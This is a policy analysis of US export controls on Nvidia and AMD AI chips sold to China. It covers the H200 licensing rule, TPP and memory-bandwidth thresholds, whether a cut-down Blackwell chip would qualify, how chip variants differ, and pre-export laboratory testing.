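# Verifying that only approved AI chips reach China

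## Which AI chips may go to China, and what has to be verified

The United States restricts, but does not ban, the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Since January 2026, US officials have been willing to license one older chip, the US company Nvidia's H200, for sale to particular Chinese buyers. They still withhold Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation of chips. This policy works only if someone can tell the permitted chips from the others, both at the border and for years afterwards in data centres that US officials may have no right to enter.

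### What the controls cover

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic behind AI models. Training or running a model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Most of these do not depend on one another, so a chip that performs thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary computer processor. Nvidia's AI chips grew out of its graphics processors, and people in the industry still call them GPUs. Each chip package contains the silicon that does the calculating and, next to it, very fast memory. A typical server holds eight packages, and a large AI company links many thousands of them in a data centre. Performance depends heavily on how fast the chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with its memory and with neighbouring chips. US regulators have limited all three speeds at different times.

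The American government wants to keep its lead over China in AI, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026). Officials also worry about military use, which *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) gives as the reason for the earlier limits. Some in government conclude that China should get no AI chips, but others disagree. When the H200 policy came out, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, argued that selling the chip under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Policy has shifted between these two positions for years, and the present rule is a compromise.

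Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS publishes a list of controlled goods, with technical thresholds for each. To export a chip that is over the threshold to a buyer located or headquartered in China, a company must apply for a licence and state what it wants to ship, how many, to whom and for what purpose. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and then refuses the application or grants it, often with conditions. Officials follow a stated review policy for each kind of case, such as a "presumption of denial", under which an application will almost always fail, or "case-by-case" review, which gives it a real chance.

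US rules can apply to chips that have never been in the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, for example, but the chip falls under US rules because TSMC uses American technology to make it. The rules also continue to apply after the sale, so a buyer may need a new licence to pass a controlled chip on to another country or user. Officials call it diversion when a chip ends up in a place or with a user that the licence or the rules do not allow.

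### From the A800 to the H200

BIS first controlled AI chips in October 2022. Its limit combined a chip's computing speed with the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia's leading data-centre products at the time, the A100 and the H100, exceeded it. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions for China with slower links but about the same computing speed. A year later BIS rewrote the limit to focus on computing performance, and both chips exceeded it. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only a small part of the H100's computing speed but kept fast memory. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

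Each time the rules tightened, a new chip followed that just met them. This also created pairs of chips with the same basic design, one allowed and one not. The H800 and H100 are one such pair, and a customs officer would have little basis for telling them apart by looking.

In August 2025 President Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with its performance reduced by 30 to 50 per cent. Reuters reported the same month that Nvidia was developing such a chip, called the B30A, with one die (a single piece of silicon) instead of the two in the full B300. Nvidia never got permission to sell it. In November The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the White House had told other agencies it would not allow the sale.

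The administration chose an older chip instead. On December 8, 2025, some weeks after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell, but it is far more powerful than the H20. Nvidia cut down every earlier chip for China, but the H200 that a Chinese company may buy under licence is the same product that Nvidia sells elsewhere.

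The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into regulation on January 13, 2026. It would now review applications to export Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). An applicant has to show that the exports will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and that the Chinese purchaser has adopted compliance procedures, including screening its own customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also have tested the product. The government also charges a 25 per cent tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States before going on to China.

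### Where the trade stands

A sale needs a US licence, but it also depends on the Chinese authorities, who control imports and have used that power.

The United States granted approvals fairly readily. By July 2026, the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies, including the internet firms Tencent and ByteDance, according to Quaggin. The telecommunications manufacturer ZTE joined the list that month, Ferreira (2026) reported in *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*. Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

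On July 14 Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin quotes him as saying at the same hearing, "Very small quantity of chips, so it's trivial." In August the Chinese authorities began to grant import licences, again case by case, and the first deliveries under them reached ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

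By November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Both figures come from Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips held there have already reached China under US rules, although China does not yet count them as imported.

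Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 but was no longer shipping them, and that its forecasts included no such sales. She did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent.

The published numbers are hard to reconcile. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion comes to $4,000 a chip, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. At $30,000 each, which is a rough guess, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, much closer to a handful of companies with 10,000 each. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or perhaps the estimate of the stock is too high. Outsiders cannot tell how many approved chips have gone to China, even to within a factor of several, although both governments license this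 part of the trade.

As of early December 2026, nobody has reported a US licence to sell any Blackwell variant to China. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia sought permission and that the administration had not approved the request. Trump said in Shenzhen in November that he would allow such sales in two or three years, once Nvidia had something newer. That would be near or after the end of his term in January 2029. A bill in Congress would block Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months.

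Some chips in the Blackwell generation, though, are weak enough to fall within the US limits. One is the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation graphics card with 84 gigabytes of memory that Nvidia introduced in September 2026 (Lilly, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of them, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* calls the card "fully compliant" with the US restrictions, so it apparently doesn't need the kind of licence the H200 does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a Bloomberg estimate that Nvidia would deliver some tens of thousands over the following months, about one per cent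 of what customers had ordered by then. Even so, an investigator who finds a Blackwell chip in a Chinese office can't conclude from that alone that anyone has broken the rules, and has to find out which Blackwell chip it is.

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in another country. BIS addressed this in November 2026 with an interim rule on remote access. According to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China must obtain US licences within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies that run data centres there.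 Renting raises separate verification problems, because the chip stays abroad and only the user is in China. This report covers only the chips that physically arrive in China.

### Five separate claims

An official, Nvidia or a Chinese buyer might say that only approved chips are reaching China. An approved chip here means a model that US rules allow to be licensed for China, in the hands of a licensed buyer. An unapproved chip is a controlled chip without a licence for the place or the buyer it reaches. The statement contains at least five separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

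1. The chip is the approved model.
2. The chip performs as its maker declared.
3. The buyer is the one on the licence.
4. The chip stays where the exporter sent it.
5. No unapproved chips arrive by other routes.

Verifying that a chip is the approved model requires evidence about that particular chip. Labels, invoices and customs forms only show what somebody wrote on them, and anyone trying to pass off one chip as another would falsify them first. Better evidence comes from the chip's silicon, or from a secret number inside it that only the manufacturer could have put there.

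Nvidia makes several products from one chip design by switching off some parts of the chip or capping the speed of others. A chip can therefore be exactly the model on the licence and still break the terms on which BIS approved it, if the maker misdescribed it or if somebody could later undo the limits. Checking this requires measuring the chip's performance. This is fairly easy for the H200, because customers around the world have used it for years and its performance is well known. It would be harder for a reduced Blackwell, and more important, because the case for selling it would depend on the reduction being real and lasting. Laboratory results also apply to the rest of a shipment only to the extent that the other chips are like the ones tested.

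Measuring a chip cannot identify its buyer, because Nvidia sells the same H200 everywhere. An H200 that a licensed company bought is physically identical to one that an unlicensed company got through a middleman, and they differ only in who has owned them. Evidence of ownership has to come from contracts, payments, company registers and records of which serial number went to whom. This evidence can be hard to interpret, since a buyer may belong to someone else. The November 2026 rule requires exporters and data centres to look into the "direct or indirect ownership" of their customers, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

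A chip's location has to be checked repeatedly, because AI chips stay useful for years and can be moved after an inspection. It may also be unclear where a chip is allowed to be. If most of a company's allowance has to stay outside the mainland, then an H200 in a mainland data centre could be lawful or not depending on which part of the allowance it came from, and 600,000 chips in Hong Kong warehouses will be moved at least once more.

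Some of this is hard, but all of it concerns chips that somebody has declared. Nvidia has a record of what it shipped under licence, so a checker can draw a sample from that record. Suppose the checker picks 300 chips at random from a large licensed consignment and finds all of them in order. If 1 per cent of the consignment were wrong, the probability of this result would be 0.99^300, or just under 5 per cent. The checker can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than one chip in a hundred is wrong. In a consignment of 600,000, that still leaves room for almost 6,000 bad chips, which is a lot of computing power, but the checker knows how large the remaining gap is and can shrink it by testing more.

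Sampling can't verify that no unapproved chips reach China by other routes, because there is no list of smuggled chips to sample from and no list of all the buildings in China that might hold them. An inspector could confirm that every licensed H200 is genuine, correctly described, and in the right place with the right owner, and still not know whether someone had smuggled in Blackwell servers the week before. The licensed trade also makes smuggled chips slightly harder to find. Before January 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data centre was strong evidence that someone had broken the rules. Now it may be there legally, so whoever finds it has to check its paperwork.

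One good sighting of an unapproved chip in China is enough to refute the claim that only approved chips get there, while even a thousand clean searches would not prove it. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, a Blackwell model barred from sale to China, on a network with links to the state-owned operator China Telecom, according to Liu, in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. In late November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) described a data centre in China whose equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of the most powerful Blackwell chips. If these reports are right, the claim in its absolute form is already false, and the open question is how many unapproved chips are in China. The sightings account for only about a hundred, and nobody can tell from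 them whether the total is a few thousand or several hundred thousand.

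## How an approved chip differs from an unapproved one

US officials distinguish approved AI chips from unapproved ones mainly by how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with its memory. Anyone with the manufacturer's specifications can work out both speeds and compare them with the limits in the regulations. It is harder to tell which chip is in the box, because Nvidia makes fast and slow products from the same silicon, and some of the differences between them are not visible.

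### How the rules measure speed

The measure of calculating speed is total processing performance, or TPP. It dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the same definition stands today in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

TPP is a total over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions, where each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula has a 2 in it because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. The first two terms therefore give the datasheet speed in TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second), and TPP is that speed times the bit length.

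The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips can use 16-bit numbers, or 8-bit and 4-bit ones, which are less precise but faster to work with. A typical AI chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so both give about the same TPP. BIS gives the example of 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits, both of which give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

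The regulation calculates TPP from a chip's ordinary, "dense" speed, but manufacturers often advertise the faster speed that many AI chips reach on "sparse" data, where the hardware skips some of the zeros. A TPP calculated from a datasheet can therefore be too high. For example, Nvidia's specifications for a board of eight H200s list 32 PFLOPS at 8 bits (one PFLOPS is 1,000 TFLOPS). That is the sparse speed, and it would give each chip a TPP of 32,000. The dense speed is half as high, about 2,000 TFLOPS per chip, so the H200's TPP is about 16,000.

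TPP is also theoretical. Officials base it on the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its literature. Real programs don't quite reach that speed, so a genuine chip will normally test somewhat below its declared TPP.

BIS uses TPP to decide which chips need a licence. A data-centre chip needs one for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Weaker chips may need one too, depending on their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. At a density of 5.92 or more, control starts at a TPP of 1,600. Another tier starts at 2,400, and the H20 sits just below it. Its 8-bit performance of 296 TFLOPS, the figure in 3DTested's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market*, gives a TPP of 2,368. BIS later wrote to Nvidia directly to require a licence for the H20 anyway, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips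 to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes the sale.

Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres face looser rules, and this part of the list does not cover those with a TPP below 4,800. That probably explains why Nvidia can offer the RTX PRO 5500 workstation card without an H200-style licence. Under the rules as written, whether a chip is controlled therefore depends partly on the maker's intentions, and laboratory tests cannot determine how a company markets a product.

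### The January 2026 limits

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added two limits for chips that already needed a licence. Officials consider an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Otherwise, the presumption of denial remains.

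Total DRAM bandwidth is the combined rate at which the chip exchanges data with DRAM, the usual kind of working memory in a computer. The definition covers memory inside the chip's package, such as the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the H200, and memory outside it, such as the cheaper type on graphics cards. It excludes traffic to memory that the chip reaches through its links to other chips, provided the applicant has included that traffic in a separate figure, the interconnect bandwidth. All other memory traffic counts, so a designer can't avoid the limit by putting the memory somewhere unusual.

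The table below gives the TPP of the main chips, at the bit length that produces the highest result.

| Chip | Bit length | Dense speed (TFLOPS) | TPP | Below 21,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 8 | 296 | 2,368 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 8 | about 2,000 | about 16,000 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 8 | under 2,625 | under 21,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4 | 9,000–10,000 | 36,000–40,000 | No |
| Nvidia B300 | 4 | 13,500–15,000 | 54,000–60,000 | No |

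The entry for AMD's MI325X is inferred from the rule. BIS names that chip and the H200 as examples that fall below both limits, and a TPP under 21,000 means fewer than 2,625 TFLOPS at 8 bits. The H200's TPP is only about three quarters of the limit, so BIS presumably set the limit with the MI325X in mind. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026), a note by lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, describes the rule as "relatively narrowly tailored" to these two products.

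The Blackwell chips have ranges because Nvidia publishes two sets of figures. Its specifications for eight-chip systems imply 9,000 TFLOPS for each B200 and 13,500 for each B300, and a footnote on its DGX B300 server page confirms that these are the dense figures. Nvidia rounds up to 10,000 TFLOPS for the original Blackwell and 15,000 for Blackwell Ultra, the design the B300 uses, in a technical article on Ultra. The upper figures are probably the legally relevant ones because the highest claim counts, but both chips are far over the limit by either set of figures.

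Nvidia's specifications list a combined memory bandwidth of 38 TB/s for eight H200s, or 4,750 GB/s each, which is below the 6,500 GB/s limit. Its datasheet for the DGX B300 lists 62 TB/s for eight chips, or 7,750 GB/s each, so the B300 also exceeds the memory limit.

The H100 passes both tests. It computes as fast as the H200, and its memory is slower, at about 3,400 GB/s. As far as speed is concerned, a chip that BIS had kept out of China since 2022 became eligible for the same review as the H200.

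Whether an H200 is an approved chip depends on where it ships from and to, as well as its speed. Case-by-case review covers exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a supplier sends the same H200 to China directly from a factory in Taiwan, or to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country, the presumption of denial still applies.

### Would the B30A qualify?

The B30A is a proposed single-die Blackwell chip for China. Nvidia never published specifications for it. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Develops China-Focused Blackwell AI Chip* (2025) cites a Reuters report that it would have about half the B300's computing power, though the specifications were not final. Most of the other details follow from cutting a B300 in half. The Institute for Progress gives it four stacks of memory instead of eight and 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia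 could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* puts the memory capacity at 144 gigabytes. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia's new B30A chip*, it would have kept NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips.

The memory bandwidth is well within the limit. For the computing speed, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 4,500 dense TFLOPS at 8 bits and 13,500 at 4 bits for the full B300. Half of each gives:

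- At 8 bits: 2,250 × 8 = 18,000
- At 4 bits: 6,750 × 4 = 27,000

The B30A, as reported, is 14 per cent below the limit at 8 bits and 29 per cent above it at 4 bits. The regulation counts the higher figure, so the chip fails. Nvidia's rounder numbers for the B300 would raise the 4-bit result to 30,000, the estimate the Institute for Progress uses. Raising the 8-bit result in the same proportion gives 20,000, which is still below the limit, so the outcome depends on the bit length with either set of figures.

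This is because Nvidia made 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster in the B300 but left dense 8-bit arithmetic unchanged. The older B200 scores 36,000 at both bit lengths, so a single-die version would score 18,000, or 20,000 on the rounder figures, and would pass. A single-die B300 would not, although a newspaper might describe either chip as "half a Blackwell."

President Trump's suggestion of cutting a Blackwell chip's performance by 30 to 50 per cent would not have been enough for a B300 either. It would leave a TPP of between 27,000 and 42,000, and getting below 21,000 takes a cut of 61 to 65 per cent.

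Nvidia could cut the B30A's 4-bit speed further, to less than 5,250 TFLOPS. If it did this by switching off more of the chip, the TPP at 8 bits would also fall, to about 14,000, which is below that of the H200. Chinese customers would not pay extra for such a chip, except perhaps for work that runs well at 4 bits. Nvidia would therefore have a strong commercial reason to slow down only the 4-bit arithmetic.

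Even if it did, and the chip came in under both limits, two of the January rule's other conditions would matter here.

The summary at the top of the rule says the policy covers chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. Nvidia was not selling the B30A anywhere by then. Mortlock and colleagues treat availability by that date as a requirement for eligibility, and if they are right, no later chip can qualify, however slow it is. But the requirement appears only in the summary. The amended regulation contains the two speed limits and a long list of certifications, with no cut-off date for the product. An exporter could argue that the regulation's text takes precedence over the summary. BIS could reply that it intended the requirement to apply, and it would probably prevail because case-by-case review leaves it free to refuse a license.

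The regulation itself caps quantities. For each kind of chip, an applicant has to show that the total TPP of its exports to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The count runs from when the chip first went on sale to US customers to the date of the application. Every chip of a single product has the same TPP, so the applicant must have shipped at least two chips to US customers for each one it exports to China or Macau. If the estimate of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is right and Nvidia kept to the cap, US customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s. BIS should know whether they did, because applicants have to report their US shipments.

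This policy caps a product's exports to China at half of its US shipments, so the cap for a chip that Nvidia sold only in China would be zero. Such a chip can't meet the current conditions, but BIS could still license it by overriding its presumption of denial or changing the rule.

Nvidia could try to solve the problem by selling the chip at home as well. Tom's Hardware mentions an earlier rumour of a very similar product for the general market, the B300A. BIS seems to identify "the same" chip by five declared specifications: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the amount of memory in the package, and peak power consumption. A B300A sold in America that matched China's B30A on all five would presumably count towards the cap, even under a different name. Some American companies might want one because of its lower price. The Institute for Progress cites reported prices of about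 $22,500 for a B30A and $53,000 for a B300. But American companies would have to buy twice as many as China did, and buy them first.

### How manufacturers make variants

The main methods of turning one chip design into several products differ a great deal in what a checker can see afterwards.

| What the maker changes | Visible from outside | Visible in software | Shows in a speed test | Visible with the package open | How hard to reverse |
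|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer dies | Sometimes, from the package | Yes | Yes | Yes | Impractical: needs a new package |
| Processing blocks disabled with fuses | No | Yes, as a lower count | Yes | Only with circuit-level analysis | Very hard, if the fuses act directly |
| Less memory | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if the test fills the memory | Yes, if stacks are missing | Very hard: the factory bonds memory into the package |
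| Slower links | No | Usually | Only if the test includes the links | No | Depends on whether fuses or firmware set the limit |
| Limits in firmware | No | Sometimes | Yes, on the day of the test | No | Possible for anyone who can install other firmware |

The software column assumes that the software reports the chip's details accurately. Normal monitoring tools display a chip's name, memory and number of processing blocks, but someone passing off one chip as another can change what the tools display. A high score on a speed test is harder to fake, because a chip can't calculate faster than its hardware allows. But a chip can easily run more slowly, and a fraudulent exporter would want a fast chip to look slow.

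An approved chip could have fewer dies than an unapproved one. The B30A, for example, has one die and the B300 has two. An inspector can count the dies by removing the cooling hardware or taking an X-ray image. Turning a B30A into a B300 would require an advanced factory to rebuild the package around a second die. However, a buyer can make up for the weaker chip by using more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same peak speed and memory bandwidth, so the limit might have little effect on a large Chinese AI company.

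**Disabled blocks.** An Nvidia processor consists largely of many copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). Large chips often come out of the factory with a few defective blocks, so manufacturers switch those off and sell the chip as a slightly slower product. They can switch off working blocks in the same way. They usually do this with an electronic fuse, a tiny element that the factory permanently alters and the chip reads when it starts up. The disabled blocks are still there and look like the working ones, so opening the package reveals very little. But the number of working SMs is a useful clue to a chip's identity, and may even leave traces in the AI models people run on it.

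Counting a chip's blocks isn't enough to determine its performance. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps Blackwell B30A For China* reports that the H20 has 41 per cent fewer cores than the H100. Its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 35 per cent lower (44 TFLOPS against 67), roughly in line with the missing cores, but its 8-bit speed in the matrix arithmetic that AI models use is 85 per cent lower. Nvidia must have slowed the matrix arithmetic by some further means, and the specifications don't show whether that was a fuse, a firmware setting or something else. A checker who counted the H20's blocks without timing the chip would overestimate its TPP about fourfold.

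An approved chip may have less memory than an unapproved one. The H100 and H200, for example, have the same computing speed, but the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has about 141. The H100's memory is also slower. Software displays the capacity immediately, and a tester can confirm it by filling the memory with data and reading it back. If the version with less memory has fewer memory stacks, the difference is visible next to the die, but if it has the same number of stacks with less memory in each, the two versions may look identical.

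Variants can also differ in which kinds of number they handle quickly. The B200 and B300 share a manufacturing process and a two-die layout, but 8-bit integer speed falls from 4.5 PFLOPS in the B200 to 0.3 in the B300, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. A short program could tell them apart by measuring that speed alone. Timings for every type of number are therefore much better evidence of which variant a chip is than one headline speed.

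### The H100 and the H800

Approved and unapproved chips are hardest to tell apart when the maker has changed very little between them. The H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia formerly sold in China, differed from the H100 in the speed of its links to other chips but almost certainly used the same silicon.

To tell the chips apart, a tester would need to time the data passing between at least two chips of the same kind, with their normal connections. Otherwise, the evidence has to come from the chip's recorded identity, either as the software displays it or in a form that Nvidia has secured cryptographically. Opening the packages wouldn't reveal the difference, and neither would timing each chip's calculations, because both kinds have the same total processing performance (TPP).

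Even without smuggling, a Chinese company with H800s had nearly everything that an H100 offers, and it lost almost nothing on work that used a single chip. Link speed once decided whether a chip was legal in China, but the 2023 limit doesn't count it, and both chips have a TPP more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The January 2026 policy doesn't limit link speed either and only requires applicants to declare it.

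### Limits in hardware and limits in software

Firmware is the low-level software that a chip loads when it starts. It controls settings such as clock speed and power, and a manufacturer can use it to slow down a whole chip or only one kind of arithmetic. A firmware limit is cheap and quick to apply. Nvidia could add one to finished chips and tighten it when the rules changed, whereas a new package takes months.

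A firmware limit, though, is much weaker evidence than a missing die that a chip will stay slow. If half the silicon is missing, the result of a speed test will still hold in three years, even if the chip is somewhere Americans can't go to retest it. A firmware setting could be changed after the test. Manufacturers protect firmware by making the chip reject any version without their digital signature, which can work well. But the checker then has to trust that nobody steals the signing key, that the signature-checking code has no serious flaw, and that the manufacturer never releases a faster version itself.

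Hardware limits are also harder to remove at scale than firmware limits. A buyer would need expensive equipment to undo a hardware limit and would have to repeat the work on every chip, ruining some of them. If someone defeats a firmware limit on one chip, the same method will probably work on all chips of that model, and it may be a file that anyone can copy.

A fuse is permanent, but the limit it sets may be reversible. In some designs the fuse disables a block of the chip directly. In others, firmware reads the fuse and switches off the block, so changing the firmware could remove the limit. Both designs perform the same in a speed test, and a laboratory could tell them apart only with the manufacturer's design documents or a long technical investigation.

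US export rules already deal with this problem for other goods, in different ways. Frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors, are subject to nuclear export controls above a certain performance threshold. Under the eCFR, exporters must consider both hardware and software constraints when deciding whether a device meets that threshold, so a software limit can keep a device below it. BIS separately controls the software that would unlock the extra performance. The rules for encryption products are stricter. They treat a dormant encryption feature as active unless it can be switched on only through a secure cryptographic mechanism.

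The entry for AI chips has no comparable instruction. It bases TPP on the highest speed "theoretically possible", which could include speed that a firmware limit prevents the chip from reaching. But it also assumes that this is the highest speed in the manufacturer's own literature, where a manufacturer would naturally print the lower, limited figure. A chip with a firmware limit can therefore be eligible under one reading and ineligible under the other. The January rule doesn't resolve this, because applicants declare the five specifications but don't have to explain what limits the chip to them.

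A B30A that Nvidia had cut down to qualify would combine both kinds of limit. Anyone with basic tools could open it and confirm that it had one die, which accounts for the drop from 54,000 to 27,000. The further reduction to just under 21,000, which would make the chip eligible, might be a firmware cap on 4-bit arithmetic.

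## Laboratory testing before export

Before a licensed H200 can leave the United States for China, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chip is no more powerful than its exporter declared. This is the only condition in the January 2026 rule that requires someone outside the deal to examine the hardware, as the others depend on documents and promises.

### From declaration to certificate

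The exporter first gives the Bureau of Industry and Security five figures for the chip: total processing performance (TPP), total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory inside the package, and peak power consumption at full TPP. Only the first two have limits, and both must be under them for case-by-case review. The exporter also has to explain any change in the specifications since the model went on sale or last shipped.

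Interconnect bandwidth is the total rate at which a chip exchanges data with everything outside its package, counting both directions. It includes the fast links to other AI chips and the ordinary connection to the rest of the server, but not traffic between dies in the same package.

The exporter then hires a laboratory, which must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing in US customs territory. No company based in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo may control the lab. The lab can't own a stake in the exporter, the Chinese recipient or any other party to the deal, and it may earn only its testing fee from the export. BIS also requires the lab to have the necessary expertise, but the rule sets no accreditation standard and lists no approved labs.

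The lab has to confirm that the TPP, the two bandwidths and the memory capacity are "at or below" the declared figures. Peak power isn't on that list, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses all five figures to decide which chips count as the same product. A careful lab might check peak power anyway, since it must certify that the application's technical claims are accurate. BIS announced that the policy requires tests of "performance and security", but the rule doesn't describe any security test.

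The lab gives its certificate to the exporter, who submits it to BIS before the chips leave. An exporter may apply for the licence first and promise to submit the certificate later. BIS also receives the lab's name and address, and has committed to routinely checking exporters' certifications, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

The rule doesn't require labs to report failed tests to BIS. An exporter whose chips fail could take them to a second lab, and BIS might see only the second lab's certificate. The lab also depends on the exporter for its fee and any future work, much as an auditor depends on the company whose accounts it checks. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time for any reason, and exporters who use that lab then lose case-by-case review until they name another. This gives exporters a reason to avoid labs with poor reputations, but BIS first has to discover that a lab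 is unreliable, perhaps by retesting some chips itself.

### The route through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China have to go through the United States first. The rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and it requires the lab to test the chips there.

The importer owes a 25 per cent tariff when the chips arrive. President Trump imposed it on January 14, 2026, the day after BIS announced its rule, in the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses, but none of these exemptions covers a chip imported for testing and then exported to China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation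 rules that out. Testing the chips in a foreign-trade zone probably wouldn't help, because customs law normally treats such zones as outside US customs territory.

The law firm Covington (2026) concludes that foreign-made chips would "presumably" pay the tariff on their way to the lab. It also notes that the tariff's technical thresholds are similar but not identical to those in the BIS rule, so a future chip could conceivably fall under one and not the other.

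The detour through an American lab probably has more to do with money than with verification. When Trump announced the H200 decision, he said the government would receive 25 per cent of the revenue, but the Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for processing export licences. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) suggests that the tariff may be a way to collect the same share legally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the trip to the lab as the means of applying the tariff. A US location does help verification somewhat, because American officials can easily visit the lab and American courts can punish it for lying. But an American-owned lab next to the factory in Taiwan could run the same tests.

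Even testing every chip would probably add little to what the exporter already has to pay in tariffs. If customs officials value an H200 at $30,000, the rough price used earlier, the exporter would owe $75 million in duty on a shipment of 10,000 chips. If a lab charged $1,000 per chip, which is only a guess, testing 300 of them would cost $300,000 and testing all 10,000 would cost $10 million.

### Measuring a chip

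Measuring a chip's speed and memory can expose a false label. An H20 labeled as an H200 would take almost seven times as long as a real H200 to do the same 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 with the same false label would match the H200's arithmetic speed but would run out of memory at 80 gigabytes.

BIS hasn't published a test procedure, but engineers can measure each declared quantity with standard methods once they mount the chip in a working server.

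A lab can measure computing speed by timing the chip as it multiplies two large matrices (grids of numbers). Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. With n = 16,384, that is 8.8 trillion operations, which an H200 at its theoretical peak would finish in 4.4 milliseconds at 8 bits. Because TPP is the highest dense result, the lab has to repeat the test with dense matrices at every bit length the chip supports.

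To measure memory bandwidth, the lab moves blocks of data far too large for the small, fast memory on the processor, so the data has to travel to and from the DRAM. Reading 100 gigabytes at the H200's rated speed of about 4,800 GB/s takes 21 milliseconds. Capacity is simpler to test because the lab only has to write a different value to every address and read them all back. Interconnect bandwidth takes more equipment to test because several chips must send and receive over all their links at once. The lab can record peak power with a meter during the matrix test.

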